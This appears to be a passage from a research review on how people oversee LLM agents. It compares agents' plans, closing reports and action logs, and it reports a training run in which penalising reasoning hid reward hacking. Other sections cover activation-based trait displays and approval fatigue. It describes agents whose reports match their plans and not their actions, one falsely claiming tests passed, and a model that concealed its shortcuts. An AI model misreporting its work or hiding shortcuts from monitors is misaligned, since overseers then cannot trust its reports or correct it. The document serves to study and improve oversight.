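Earlier frameworks mostly assumed that the display accurately showed what the system was doing. The SAT model covers whether an agent shows its reasons but barely addresses whether it acted on them. The assumption was a fair simplification for a vehicle-choosing aid whose bar graphs came directly from its calculation. A language model produces its plan, reasoning and summary as text, and nothing guarantees that the text matches what drove its actions.

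Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, checked agents' accounts of their work against their actions in 5,851 real programming sessions. They compared each session's plan, closing report and action log, which the surrounding software records without the model's help. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, the report referred to about 9% of the actions.

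The low figure is not alarming in itself, because any useful summary leaves most things out. The researchers also tested whether reports described what the agent had planned instead of what it had done. They reduced each record to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running, and measured how much of one sequence appears in another in the same order.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit the code and run the tests. It reads two files, makes two edits and stops. It then reports that it edited the code and ran the tests.

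- **Divergence** is the share of the plan missing from the log. Two of the three planned steps appear there, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.
- **Repair** is the share of the report that fits the plan minus the share that fits the log. Both claims fit the plan and one fits the log, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2, or 0.5.

A positive repair score means that the report is closer to the plan than to the work. The median score was zero across the sessions where the researchers could compare all three records, so reports were not generally closer to the plan. But scores rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Reports tended to match the log when agents kept to their plans, and to be closer to the plan when agents departed from it.

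Some of this correlation may come from how the measures are defined, because both scores tend to rise when a log lacks a planned type of action. Individual cases are easier to interpret. One report stated that all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files and no test run.

The researchers could not establish how often reports are false. When simple rules could not match a claim to the log, they had a language model judge whether the log supported it, then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model found support for 67% of the claims and the human reader for 36%, so automatic checkers of this kind may be too lenient to replace a person.

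Plans are also an unreliable guide to what agents will do, since the agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do. Departing from a plan is often sensible, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that it did not predict whether developers later had to change the code. But someone who read only the plan would still be wrong about what the agent did.

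Training can also push reasoning and behavior apart. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty reached the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. Researchers were looking for reward hacking, which means earning a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

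| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty had caused the model to discuss them less.

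Written reasoning is useful evidence only while nobody rewards the model for how that reasoning sounds. If a company trained its agent to sound careful and honest, perhaps because customers preferred it, the agent could learn the wording without the behavior. The level 2 display would then look better but give the operator less information.

### Displays built from a model's internal activity

Another approach is to measure what happens inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, did this for six traits in a small chatbot, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

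A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. For each trait, the researchers averaged the activations while the model showed the trait, did the same while it showed the opposite, and subtracted. The result, v, is a direction that stands for the trait. They then took the activations just before each reply, a, and calculated how far they pointed in that direction:

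s = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖²

Suppose the vectors had two numbers each instead of thousands, with v for empathy equal to (2, 0) and a equal to (1, 5). Then a · v is 2 and ‖v‖² is 4, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. A negative score would suggest a lack of empathy. The score is available before the reply begins, so it can be used to predict how empathetic the reply will be.

In one experiment, 246 people chatted with a bot for ten minutes and then rated its traits. One group had no display, another saw a chart of the bot's scores at the start, and a third saw a chart that updated after every message. People with either chart gave ratings closer to the bot's average scores than people without one (d = −0.36, a modest reduction in error). The updating chart worked better than the fixed one. People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the bot, although their accuracy did not justify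 it.

The main weakness is that the researchers judged the ratings against the same scores that the charts displayed, so people with a chart had already seen much of what counted as the correct answer. Situation awareness tests have the same problem when only one group's screen contains the answer. One participant found the bot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The researchers counted this as a large error because the internal score was negative throughout, but if the replies did read as kind, it isn't obvious that the participant was wrong.

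The scores closely tracked how strongly the researchers' instructions told the model to show each trait, but that check did not compare the scores with independent readers' opinions of the conversations. A stronger test would measure whether the display helps people predict something they can verify separately, such as whether the bot will endorse a false claim in its next reply. The method would also need testing on agents that take actions, because a chatbot's tone is very different from an agent's decision to delete a file.

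### Which older findings carry over

Complacency carries over most clearly from earlier automation to agents built on language models. Mitchell and colleagues describe a version specific to these agents, "approval fatigue," in which people who are repeatedly asked for permission stop reading what they approve. The nuclear experiments raised the possibility that having an agent stop for confirmation would get crews involved in the work again. If it does, the stops probably have to be few enough that people give each one real attention.

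Wu and colleagues' results suggest that checkable information remains valuable with agents built on language models. The new difficulty is that several apparently separate sources may come from the same model. A plan, a chain of reasoning and a summary that agree are weaker evidence than one test result recorded by other software.

Much less is known about watching an agent while it works. Most of these experiments asked people to judge a finished run, which is closer to explaining it afterwards than to the live displays in the SAT model. None paused a running agent to test situation awareness with SAGAT. Wu and colleagues came closest by asking people afterwards which steps and tools the agent had used. People with the graph recalled 94% of the steps, and those without it recalled 78%.

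Pu and colleagues studied the time users spend waiting while an agent runs. Their software, Sidecar, adds a panel beside the agent that lists decisions the user had not specified and suggests directions to explore. Sixteen people tried it while building a web application or making a video. They switched away less, felt more involved and noticed gaps in their own instructions. They also reported more mental workload, partly because they had to work out what the suggestions meant, especially those for many steps ahead. The suggestions were about what the user might want next, so the study does not show whether a forecast of the agent's own actions would help or be as mentally demanding.

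Forecasts would matter most before irreversible actions. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, about one action in 300 matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. A closing summary reports such a command too late, and a person who has approved hundreds of harmless steps is poorly prepared to notice it. A level 3 display could warn of an expected deletion some minutes ahead, listing what is likely to be lost and the assumption under which the deletion is safe.

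The model would also write that forecast, so it could be as misleading as a summary. But a forecast, unlike a chain of reasoning, can soon be checked against what happens. If an agent predicts that the tests will pass or that the job will take ten minutes, other software can compare the prediction with the log. Over a long task, the operator would build up a record of how often the agent had been right, independent of the agent's own account. Researchers could test the idea by giving people forecasts, with or without this record, and measuring how often they stop a harmful step in time and how often they interrupt a harmless one.
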